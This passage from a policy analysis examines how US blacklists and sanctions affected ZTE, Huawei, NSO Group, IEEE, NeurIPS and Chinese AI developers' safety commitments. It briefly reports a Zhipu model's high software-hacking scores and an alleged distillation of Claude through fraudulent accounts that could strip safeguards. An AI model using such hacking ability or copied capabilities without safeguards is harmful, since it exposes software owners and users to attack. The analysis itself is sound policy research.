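NSO may have both lobbied and improved its conduct. There is some evidence that its business continued elsewhere. In June 2022, seven months after the listing, Bulgaria licensed Circles BG, an NSO subsidiary in Sofia, to sell servers and storage worth €40,000 to Azerbaijan's foreign intelligence service. 24 Chasa's *България разрешила продажбата на шпионски софтуер за Сърбия и Мексико*, which draws on reporting by Politico and Human Rights Watch, adds that the findings do not show that the exports were illegal or that anyone misused the equipment. Still, the American listing did not stop a European government from approving a sale by part of the group.

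An ordinary lawsuit against NSO produced a much more specific demand. WhatsApp sued the company for hacking its users, and in October 2025 a judge ordered NSO to stop targeting them. The judge also cut the punitive damages from the jury's $167 million to $4 million, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). The order protects only WhatsApp's users, and the reduced damages would do little to deter a profitable business.

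Governments began writing rules for the whole industry soon after the listing. In March 2023 the United States and ten other governments issued a joint statement on commercial spyware, promising to limit their own use, stop exports to users likely to misuse it, and share information. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024, bringing in companies, academics and civil society groups as well as governments, according to RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*. The process covers commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware.

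In April 2025 the Pall Mall Process produced a code for governments, which makes recommendations for states as regulators, customers and users of these tools. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes it as "voluntary and non-binding". The Paris conference that launched the code brought together 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), but only 21 governments backed it at first. Lawfare later put the number at 25. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the organisers then began consulting on a second code, for the companies themselves.

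Governments agreed on new norms after NSO's listing, so blacklisting a company does not always stop them from agreeing on rules. This does not show that the listing helped. Spyware had reached members of the European Parliament, British officials and American diplomats, according to Freedom House, so governments had their own reasons to act. Journalists had also exposed the scale of Pegasus surveillance in July 2021, four months before the listing. The listing may have made the later statement more credible, because the United States had already penalized a company from a friendly country. Lawfare noted at the time that the decision could strain relations with Israel, although Washington had reportedly warned the Israeli government in advance.

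The other governments backed rules about spyware but not the listing itself, which remained an American decision. They agreed mainly on how governments should behave, so the code can partly succeed without NSO's cooperation if governments buy less spyware and license fewer exports. But supporters of the process worried in 2025 about winning over the industry while the market was still growing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (2025).

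A growing market makes it easier for competitors to take a listed company's customers. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware trade, and describes vendors that change their names and move between jurisdictions. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence commander, co-founded Circles and later started Intellexa, a group of companies that sells a rival spyware called Predator. Intellexa dates from 2019, before NSO was listed, but it gave governments another supplier. A customer's switch from Pegasus to Predator would reduce NSO's sales without protecting the people being targeted.

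Washington then sanctioned Intellexa too. The Treasury put several people connected with it on the SDN List in 2024 and removed three of them in December 2025. An American official said that each had shown steps to separate from the group, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025), which suggests that the removals rewarded changed conduct. But a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab questioned whether, and when, the three had fully stepped away, as MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* reports. The Treasury published no explanation, so other spyware executives who wanted the same relief would not know how to earn it.

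### From telecoms and spyware to AI

A rule that AI developers must test their models resembles the demands on Huawei more than those on ZTE. A government can confirm a payment in a day, but it needs skilled people and access to the model to judge whether a developer has tested it well. Fixing the faults that tests find may also take years or be beyond anyone's current ability. A government could still follow the example of ZTE's second settlement by asking for things it can check, such as access for outside testers or a deadline for publishing results, and by stating what the developer gets in return. The British inspections suggest that access would reveal a great deal, even if some faults remained unrepaired.

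ZTE's dependence on American suppliers is harder to reproduce with AI developers. ZTE's business stopped within weeks of the ban, whereas the AI developer Zhipu said its own listing would not significantly affect its business. ZTE also accepted American monitors, and Beijing might forbid an AI developer to do the same.

NSO's case is a more encouraging precedent for making norms than for changing the listed company. Governments could agree to buy only AI models that have passed certain tests, and a blacklisted developer could not veto that. But governments are NSO's only official customers, whereas AI developers sell to millions of businesses and individuals, and some give their models away. Rules for government buyers would therefore cover much less of the market. Also, the governments that developed the spyware code were mostly on good terms, and the most prominent company came from a friendly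 country. An AI norm without China would exclude a country that is home to several frontier developers.

The table compares the three cases. The entries on wider norms record what followed each measure, which the measure may not have caused.

| | ZTE | Huawei in Britain | NSO Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the government demand? | Truthful answers and audits; later also money, a new board and monitors | Access to software, then repairs to faulty engineering | Nothing specific; the listing implied an end to sales to abusive customers |
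| Could complying end the measure? | Yes for the export ban, after Trump intervened; no for later restrictions | Not after July 2020, when American sanctions drove the decision | Possibly, by petition, but without public conditions |
| What did the company do? | Lied under the suspended ban, then met the main terms within weeks once it took effect | Gave access and promised $2 billion, but made slow repairs | Denied wrongdoing and lobbied; a subsidiary won an export licence in Bulgaria |
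| Did wider norms follow? | No clear sign of any | Security duties for all British public telecoms providers | A joint statement and a voluntary code for governments |

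## What happens when listed companies are barred from standards bodies and conferences?

A listed company can lose its place in the meetings where engineers write standards and researchers compare methods, even if the law behind the listing contains no rule about meetings. The Entity List's licence requirement can cover technology as well as goods. Under US export rules, "technology" includes unpublished technical know-how, which a person can export through conversation. An American engineer who explains an unpublished chip design to a Huawei employee has released technology to a listed company, even if both are in California.

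The export rules do not cover information already public or presented at a conference open to any qualified person. They also exempt a manuscript that an author sends to a journal's reviewers in the hope of publication. Standards committees are harder to classify because many admit only members and circulate drafts for months before publishing.

A company lawyer deciding whether an engineer may attend a meeting has good reason to say no. Suppose attending is worth $50,000 to the company and the lawyer sees a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty (the figures are invented). The expected penalty is $100,000, so the engineer stays at home, even though the meeting is 99 per cent likely to be lawful. Conference organisers, who often rely on volunteers, face a similar choice. Organisers and other third parties over-comply when they avoid dealings that the law allows.

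### IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

IEEE, a US-based engineering association, publishes many of the leading computing journals and writes standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in mid-May 2019. Later that month, IEEE told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. Those employees could still join IEEE, submit papers and attend its conferences.

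IEEE probably had no need to exclude anyone, because the export rules already exempted manuscripts that authors sent to reviewers with the intent to publish. The restriction did fit the reasoning behind those rules, since reviewers see technical work before the public does.

Chinese researchers protested within days. A Peking University professor publicly resigned from her IEEE editorial posts, and the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, suspended cooperation with IEEE's Communications Society. On 2 June IEEE lifted the restriction, saying the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to its publications. It said it had only wanted to protect its members and volunteers from legal risk.

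The protest and the clarification came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The protest may have made IEEE ask the department more urgently, but without an answer IEEE would have had to keep the restriction or accept the risk of lifting it. The exclusion of Huawei's reviewers lasted only a few days, so it can't have done much direct damage to research.

IEEE had faced a similar problem in 2004, when the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* recounts that IEEE's journals could then continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Over-caution can therefore start with the government's own strict reading of the law, as it did in that case, and not only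 with private lawyers.

### Three rules for standards work

The trouble in standards bodies lasted much longer. Huawei was one of the largest contributors to 5G standards, so American companies could hardly take part without meeting its engineers. BIS anticipated part of the problem and in May 2019 issued a temporary licence that let companies deal with Huawei as needed to develop 5G standards in recognised bodies. In August it dropped that permission and published general advice on which exchanges the export rules covered. Companies then had to work out whether a particular committee was open enough to fall outside those rules.

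BIS replaced this advice with an explicit exemption in June 2020. Companies could release certain technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, but only to help write or revise a standard. The exemption covered only technology under the lightest controls. The Commerce Department said that uncertainty about the rules had led American companies to participate less in standards work, and that Huawei's listing should not stop them from contributing.

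The department was mainly worried about American influence. If American engineers stayed away while Huawei's attended, Huawei would have more say over the standard, and American companies might later have to build products around its choices. The listing had therefore weakened the position of companies BIS wanted to strengthen. Letting American companies back in also brought them into contact with Huawei, but BIS did not present that contact as a way to improve Huawei's conduct.

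The 2020 exemption applied only to Huawei's group, although other listed companies also sat on standards committees. In September 2022 BIS extended it to every organisation on the Entity List, saying that companies were still holding back from standards work because the earlier rule had not removed their doubts. The extended exemption also covered software, again mostly under the lightest controls, and some encryption technology. In July 2024 BIS revised its definition of standards-related activity so that worries about export law would not keep American companies from joining and leading legitimate standards work.

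BIS needed three rules in about four years, which suggests that guidance alone did not overcome companies' caution. The rules do not show how much participation was lost or later recovered, since the department relied largely on what companies told it. A better test would count American delegates and technical proposals before and after each rule, and compare committees that had listed members with committees that had none. Even then, a fall in American proposals after May 2019 could partly reflect the pandemic or Chinese companies' growing investment in 5G.

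AI standards raise the same problem. An engineer from a listed Chinese developer can join the international committee on AI standards through China's national delegation. The exemption should cover much of what she and an American delegate would discuss, such as how to document a model or report an accident. It would not cover technology for designing advanced chips, which is under tighter control. Shared tests for dangerous abilities might also be difficult, because the 2022 exemption was for standards that participants intended to publish, and developers may want to keep test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

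### NeurIPS changes its rule

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a non-profit foundation in California, is one of the most important meetings in AI research. It has disclosure rules, though it does not write safety standards. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors must complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. They should also explain foreseeable harms and put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. Researchers who stop submitting papers no longer have to meet these requirements.

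On 23 March 2026 the foundation published its handbook for that year's conference. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference had explicitly tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions for the first time. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions.

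News reports differed on which institutions the rule excluded. Yicai Global (2026) wrote that it applied to organisations on the Entity List, while The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* described a ban on entities under US sanctions, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) did not name the lists but admitted that the handbook had linked to a government sanctions tool that covered far more than the law required NeurIPS to follow. The tool, OFAC's search page, covers the SDN List and several milder Treasury lists.

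One of the milder lists names companies that the Treasury links to China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei and SMIC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis of the episode, points out that this list only stops Americans from trading the companies' securities, not from reviewing their papers. A company only on the Commerce Department's Entity List would not have appeared in the Treasury's tool, although the handbook's reference to "trade restrictions" made the confusion understandable.

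| List | What it restricts | Handbook of 23 March | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Nearly all dealings with the listed party | Barred | Barred, along with affiliates |
| Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Trading in the companies' securities | Barred | Allowed |
| Entity List | Supplying goods, software and technology without a licence | Not in the linked tool | Allowed, unless the organisation is also an SDN or its affiliate |

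The foundation had therefore acted as if a ban on buying companies' shares also barred it from reading their papers. Baptista reported for Reuters that the foundation's earlier restrictions had applied only to the SDN List. It blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

### Four days of protest

The CCF responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit no papers, the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily (2026) reported. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues if NeurIPS did not promptly correct the rule. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that the reviewing boycott was especially threatening, because a conference can make up for fewer submissions by accepting a larger share of them, but losing reviewers makes its reviews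 worse.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger national organisation for scientists, condemned the rule on 26 March. The next day, its *Statement* (2026) ended CAST's funding for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the money to other conferences. CAST also stopped recognising papers from that year's conference as representative achievements in applications for its own projects, but it would still acknowledge a paper's academic influence if one of China's national scientific societies had evaluated it fairly.

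Researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers for the conference, though she had no tie to a listed institution. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

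NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised on 27 March, soon after CAST announced its funding decision. The timing suggests the protests mattered, but NeurIPS also had to correct a legal mistake, and critics outside China were pressing it to do so. A quieter complaint from a few lawyers might have produced the same correction more slowly.

The corrected rule may still go further than it needs to. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page bars SDNs and anyone whom the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It does not define "affiliated", which could cover much looser connections than OFAC's half-ownership rule does. An author with a part-time post at a company linked to an SDN would have trouble telling from the page whether she could submit. The page also places OFAC in the State Department, although it is part of the Treasury.

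The law may not require NeurIPS to reject every SDN's paper. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has directly decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. Sanctions law exempts information, but the exemption may cover only finished work, not the help reviewers give while an author is revising. The foundation could ask OFAC for a licence or written guidance. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that it would be useful to know whether the organisers had asked for an exemption.

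### After the apology

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported on 19 April that CAST had kept its position after the apology. One Chinese researcher was still unsure whether to submit a paper, partly because his co-authors worked for institutions and companies with different constraints. Another, who had helped run the conference's reviewing, said many of his peers had decided not to submit. They feared that others in China would consider submitting "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers.

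The broad ban at NeurIPS was in force for four days, before submissions had opened. According to NeurIPS, submissions opened on 15 April, nearly three weeks after the reversal, and full papers were due on 6 May. The original rule therefore did not prevent Chinese researchers without ties to an SDN from submitting papers. Any who stayed away did so because of the boycott, distrust of the organisers or some other reason.

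Neither CAST nor the CCF appears to have announced an end to its boycott. The CCF's position is particularly unclear because it had demanded equal rights for all institutions, and the corrected rule still excludes SDNs. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University page still shows NeurIPS, with its 2026 deadlines, in the top rank of the CCF's recommended conferences. This is weak evidence that the CCF did not carry out its threat, because the page is not the CCF's own list and may be out of date.

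Some Chinese researchers stayed involved in the conference. Its website, updated after papers had been accepted, still listed organisers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. The boycott was therefore incomplete, but these organisers are too few to indicate what thousands of potential authors did.

There is no public breakdown of the 2026 submissions by country, and attendance figures will not be available until the main meeting, which runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December. Other changes will make the boycott's effect harder to measure. Total submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from just under 9,500 to more than 21,500, so the number of Chinese papers could rise even as their share falls. Chinese researchers also face different visa problems in Australia than in the United States, which could raise their attendance despite the boycott.

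Estimates of China's earlier share differ as well. The Wire China cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions' share of accepted papers at only 12 to 15 per cent, though about half the papers involved researchers with a Chinese academic background. Comparing one of these figures with a 2026 figure calculated another way could suggest a collapse or surge that never happened. A reliable comparison would have to use the same method for both years, and ideally include other large AI conferences that had no such dispute.

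### Who caused the harm?

American designations made the NeurIPS dispute possible, but they did not require most of the exclusion in the handbook. NeurIPS had barred SDNs before without a comparable protest. It also excluded companies such as Huawei because it read the law too broadly, as IEEE did when it banned Huawei reviewers. In standards work, the listing itself was more to blame, because the export rules did cover some private technical exchanges and BIS took more than a year after listing Huawei to write an exemption.

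Most of the harm that outlasted the NeurIPS reversal came from the organised response. CAST withdrew funding from Chinese scholars who had done nothing wrong, including those at institutions not on any American list, and gave them a career reason to avoid a conference that would have accepted their papers. If the episode reduces Chinese participation in 2026, the corrected rule can directly explain only the absence of SDNs and their affiliates.

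CAST's supporters could reply that the boycott was the only leverage Chinese scientists had. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that the foundation's 2025 board had no members from mainland Chinese institutions. Some continued pressure after the apology could also discourage another over-broad rule, since the foundation might change its reading of the law again. But this argument is weaker once the foundation has admitted and corrected the mistake, because a conference, like a listed developer, has less reason to correct its next mistake if correcting the last one brought no relief.

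The dispute also gave Chinese institutions a reason to build alternatives. A scientist involved in a Chinese AI conference told The Wire China that CAST and other national bodies had approached organisers about making domestic conferences more competitive. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reports that CAST stressed self-reliance, already a national priority, when it condemned the rule. The handbook may therefore have sped up a plan that CAST already favoured. If researchers move to Chinese conferences, foreign scientists could still attend but would have less influence over the disclosure rules.

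Longer trends make it hard to isolate the effect of either conference dispute. Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019. Huawei's listing and the IEEE dispute both happened that year, but visa restrictions and American investigations of scholars with Chinese ties also discouraged contact. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe, and he limits his own contact with Chinese colleagues although his research is public.

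### Does an exemption cure the problem?

An explicit exemption should help where lawyers are the main obstacle. In the invented example above, if a clear rule cut the chance of a penalty from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty would fall from $100,000 to $10,000, and sending the engineer would be worthwhile. IEEE's quick reversal after hearing from the Commerce Department fits this explanation.

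But the exemption for standards work would not have prevented the NeurIPS dispute. It is part of the Commerce Department's export rules, while the handbook relied on the Treasury's sanctions. It also covers writing standards, not reviewing research papers. To give conferences a clear answer, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, would have to publish guidance on peer review and say whether it applies to authors who work for a specially designated national (SDN). For companies that are not SDNs, existing law allows far more than the first NeurIPS rule did, so the organisers mainly needed to read it correctly.

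Even with an American exemption, Beijing may still refuse to fund conference travel, and Chinese managers may still fear that attending would hurt their careers. An exemption would work best if BIS and OFAC published it on the day they listed a company, before organisers excluded anyone or Chinese institutions organised a boycott. BIS came close with Huawei, issuing a temporary licence within days of the listing. But the licence permitted work on 5G standards for only three months, and American companies then waited until June 2020 for a replacement.

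## Did Chinese AI developers keep their safety commitments after being listed?

Zhipu is the most useful case because it had made a public safety promise, with a deadline, before the US government acted against it. In May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List on 16 January 2025, less than a month before the main promise was due in February.

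### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its frontier models, such as misuse by bad actors. Under the full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, a company must also set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it chose them. It must describe how it will keep its models below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If nothing can keep the risk below the thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

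The companies also promised to red-team their models and to report publicly on what the models can and can't do. In red-teaming, people inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information, but they should share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

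Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but nobody can tell whether a company will hold back a dangerous model until it has built one. The promise to publish was also harder for some companies to keep than for others. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before, so it was agreeing to something it already did. A company starting from nothing had about nine months to write a framework.

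Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory in Seoul. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Singer doubts that their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. He gives no firm reason for it, but observes that Beijing often launches a Chinese version of an international project before joining it. For example, in 2023 it announced its own AI governance initiative two weeks before signing the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. Companies that expected a Chinese version may have preferred to wait for it.

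Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments in early 2025, after Zhipu was listed in January. This counts against the idea that blacklisting one Chinese company would immediately scare others away from norms made abroad. The evidence is modest because both companies may have decided to join before the listing, and signing required little of them. Britain and South Korea organised the commitments, so a Chinese company could also sign without appearing to give in to Washington.

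### The Chinese version

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and 14 other companies signed the Chinese version, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised it. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 companies had not made promises of this kind before, which implies that Zhipu signed both sets.

The two texts share some identical language. Both include red-teaming, openness about a model's abilities and limits, and staff responsible for safety. The Chinese text goes further on data security and open-source models, but it leaves out the main part of the Seoul agreement, the thresholds and the plan for what to do when a model crosses one. A company could therefore keep every promise in the Chinese text and still break its Seoul promise. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought thresholds too restrictive at a time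 when it wanted to show support for the industry.

Singer sees the Chinese commitments as a sign that companies in both countries are converging, and thinks the ministry's backing gives them weight. An earlier pledge from the same alliance led to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's goals for AI limit what companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. "Safety" in a Chinese company's report could mean that its model won't help make a weapon or that it won't discuss a forbidden political subject, so similar wording is weak evidence of a shared norm until somebody compares the companies' tests.

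In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The association calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from it.

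An anonymous reader disputes this account in a comment under their article. The reader says that the July document was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had reported that same month on how they had carried out the original commitments. If so, DeepSeek had not withdrawn. The comment links to a page on the website of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that announced the original commitments. Even if DeepSeek did pull back, it was not on the Entity List, so a listing can't have been the cause.

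### Zhipu after the listing

BIS listed Zhipu for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, and Zhipu replied that it had always followed the highest safety standards. The Seoul commitments do not ban military work, so the listing and Zhipu's promise concerned different conduct. Even an excellent framework published in February 2025 would not have had to address BIS's complaint, so the listing gave Zhipu no new reason to keep its promise.

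Zhipu did not keep its Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu still had no published framework as of 3 June 2026, nearly 17 months after its listing. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index averages the grades that seven outside experts give to nine developers. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, received a D-minus overall. It got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, because the reviewers found little to assess.

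In Zhipu's favour, the same index describes it as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products and a working system for responding to incidents. Zhipu also completed the institute's survey on safety practices, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not. So a company on an American blacklist answered an American organisation's questions when unlisted companies did not. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the backlash theory, in which the listing would have made such answers look disloyal. However, a survey is much easier to complete than a framework because it doesn't commit the company to anything.

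Zhipu came closer to the spirit of the Seoul commitments in August 2026. It had trained a new model, GLM-5.3, to find security flaws in software. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of that skill, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu said the model was so capable that it would delay releasing the weights (the trained parameters) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

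Zhipu, a listed developer, slowed this release because the model had a dangerous ability, and told the public why. But it published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private. The scores it published show how well the model attacks software, which is also good advertising, but outsiders can learn little from them about how well the safeguards work. Zhipu admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

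*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. It also reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, became popular under the name Ox Alpha before Zhipu confirmed developing it. Until people knew the model was Zhipu's, they could not hold the company to its promises about it.

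The delay came 19 months after the listing, and other possible causes were more recent. American developers had begun to restrict their own hacking models, and Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. Unlisted Chinese companies were also paying attention to these risks. By October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, was covering new curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot AI's model Kimi.

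### How other developers compare

Unlisted companies also missed the deadline, which is the best reason to doubt that the listing caused Zhipu to miss it. MiniMax and 01.ai had published no framework by October 2025, but they had joined only weeks before the summit in France and had much less time to prepare. Mistral is a better comparison because it signed in Seoul on the same day as Zhipu and the United States had not listed it. It also had no framework by June 2026.

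All five American signatories in the index had published one. They had more practice with such documents and faced new state laws in California and New York, and both factors are unrelated to the Entity List.

| Developer | Treatment by the US government | Commitments | Published before 2025 | Published since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | On the Entity List since January 2025 | Seoul and Chinese | No framework | No framework by June 2026; test scores and a delayed release for GLM-5.3 |
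| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | On the Entity List since March 2025 | Not a Seoul signatory; belongs to China's AI safety association | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| DeepSeek | Accused of supporting the military; not on the Entity List | Chinese | No framework | No framework by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Accused of supporting the military | Chinese | No framework | No framework by June 2026; some results on misaligned behaviour |
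| MiniMax and 01.ai | Not on the Entity List when they signed | Seoul, from early 2025 | No framework | No framework by October 2025 |
| Mistral | No listing | Seoul | No framework | No framework by June 2026 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | American, so BIS cannot list them | Seoul | Frameworks at some, including OpenAI | Frameworks at all five by June 2026 |

Publishing a framework does not ensure that a company keeps its commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model nears a dangerous limit, some of them because competitors might not pause. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so this is not automatically a breach, but it does weaken the agreement's most demanding commitment at companies that no government had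 blacklisted. Having a framework does not guarantee a higher overall score from the reviewers either. They gave xAI, which has one, 0.65 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, and Zhipu, which has none, 0.88.

Grades from earlier editions don't isolate an effect of the listing either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Zhipu fell from a D to a D-minus and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba stayed at a D-minus. These grades all came after Zhipu's listing, so they can't show whether it was doing better before.

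Test results are more common than frameworks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. Concordia published its annual report on AI safety in China on 14 July 2026. The measure is generous, because a developer that published results for only one of six models would still count. Thorbecke doesn't name the five, so the figure can't show whether listed developers report less than unlisted ones.

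Chinese institutions can write a framework if they want to. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues note that the lab used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Beijing evidently had no general objection to such publications. Zhipu may have lacked the staff or the motivation, or it may have seen that nobody was punishing companies that missed the deadline.

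### The Beijing Academy and contact with foreigners

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence made no commitments at Seoul, so its case is more useful for studying participation in talks. It is a non-profit research centre that brings together much of the city's technical work on AI, and it belongs to the Chinese safety association that restated the Seoul commitments. BIS listed the academy in March 2025, a month after the association launched in Paris.

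Elmgren and colleagues call the listing a particular obstacle to American-Chinese exchange. The Entity List permits non-commercial contact, but they say its boundaries are unclear on a subject as technical as AI, and that a listing is "sure to have a chilling effect". American companies' caution in standards bodies is consistent with this, but the chilling effect is a prediction, and Elmgren and colleagues don't report any cancelled visit or project.

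Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety four months after the listing. The association also held well-attended panels with foreign experts on subjects such as technical verification. The listing of one member therefore did not isolate the whole association, but foreign researchers may have avoided the academy and worked with unlisted members such as Tsinghua University instead. Checking this would require counting joint papers and foreign visitors at both the academy and Tsinghua before and after March 2025.

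### Military support and model copying

American officials have accused DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba of supporting China's army. The Future of Life Institute reports that Zhipu and Alibaba publicly deny this, but records no denial from DeepSeek. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence work.

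American officials can reply that it matters whose army a developer helps, which is a coherent reason for denying Zhipu chips. But it gives Chinese developers no reason to think that careful testing would keep them off the list. Zhipu's case may even suggest the opposite, since it was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments in Seoul and BIS listed it eight months later.

The second accusation comes from a competitor, Anthropic. In February 2026 it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A developer can legally distil its own large model into a cheaper one, but Anthropic described the three companies' distillation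 of Claude as "industrial-scale" attacks on its property.

Anthropic is well placed to detect copying because it can see its own account records, but it also has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals. The Seoul commitments don't cover copying a competitor's answers. The allegation still matters for safety, because a copied model may gain the original's skills without its safeguards. It could also damage cooperation directly, since signatories agreed to work towards sharing information and Anthropic is unlikely to share test methods with a company it accuses of fraud. If the allegation is true, MiniMax gave another signatory good reason not to trust it after joining the agreement, and resentment at being listed can't explain this because MiniMax was not on the Entity List.

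### Other explanations

These cases allow only narrow conclusions. After it was listed, Zhipu did not publish the framework it had promised, but it did disclose some safety information to foreigners. It is unknown whether Zhipu would have done more without the listing, partly because other things were affecting Chinese developers at the same time.

Chinese regulation is probably the most important factor. AI providers in China must remove illegal content, retrain the models that produced it and report the incident to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute thinks the grades of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect these rules rather than the companies' own safety leadership. A developer that already reports to Chinese officials may see little point in publishing a second account for foreigners.

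State testing could also replace a company's own disclosures. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT left most of the models anonymous, according to a translation of the results in ChinAI's newsletter *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), so the public couldn't tell whether Zhipu's models were better or worse than those of its unlisted rivals.

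Zhipu also became answerable to shareholders. *China AI News Daily* (China AI News Digest, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a Shanghai newspaper was calling it the world's first publicly traded large-model company. A company with outside investors has reasons to look responsible and answer questions about risk, so Zhipu's survey answers and the GLM-5.3 delay could have been motivated more by investors than by anything BIS did.

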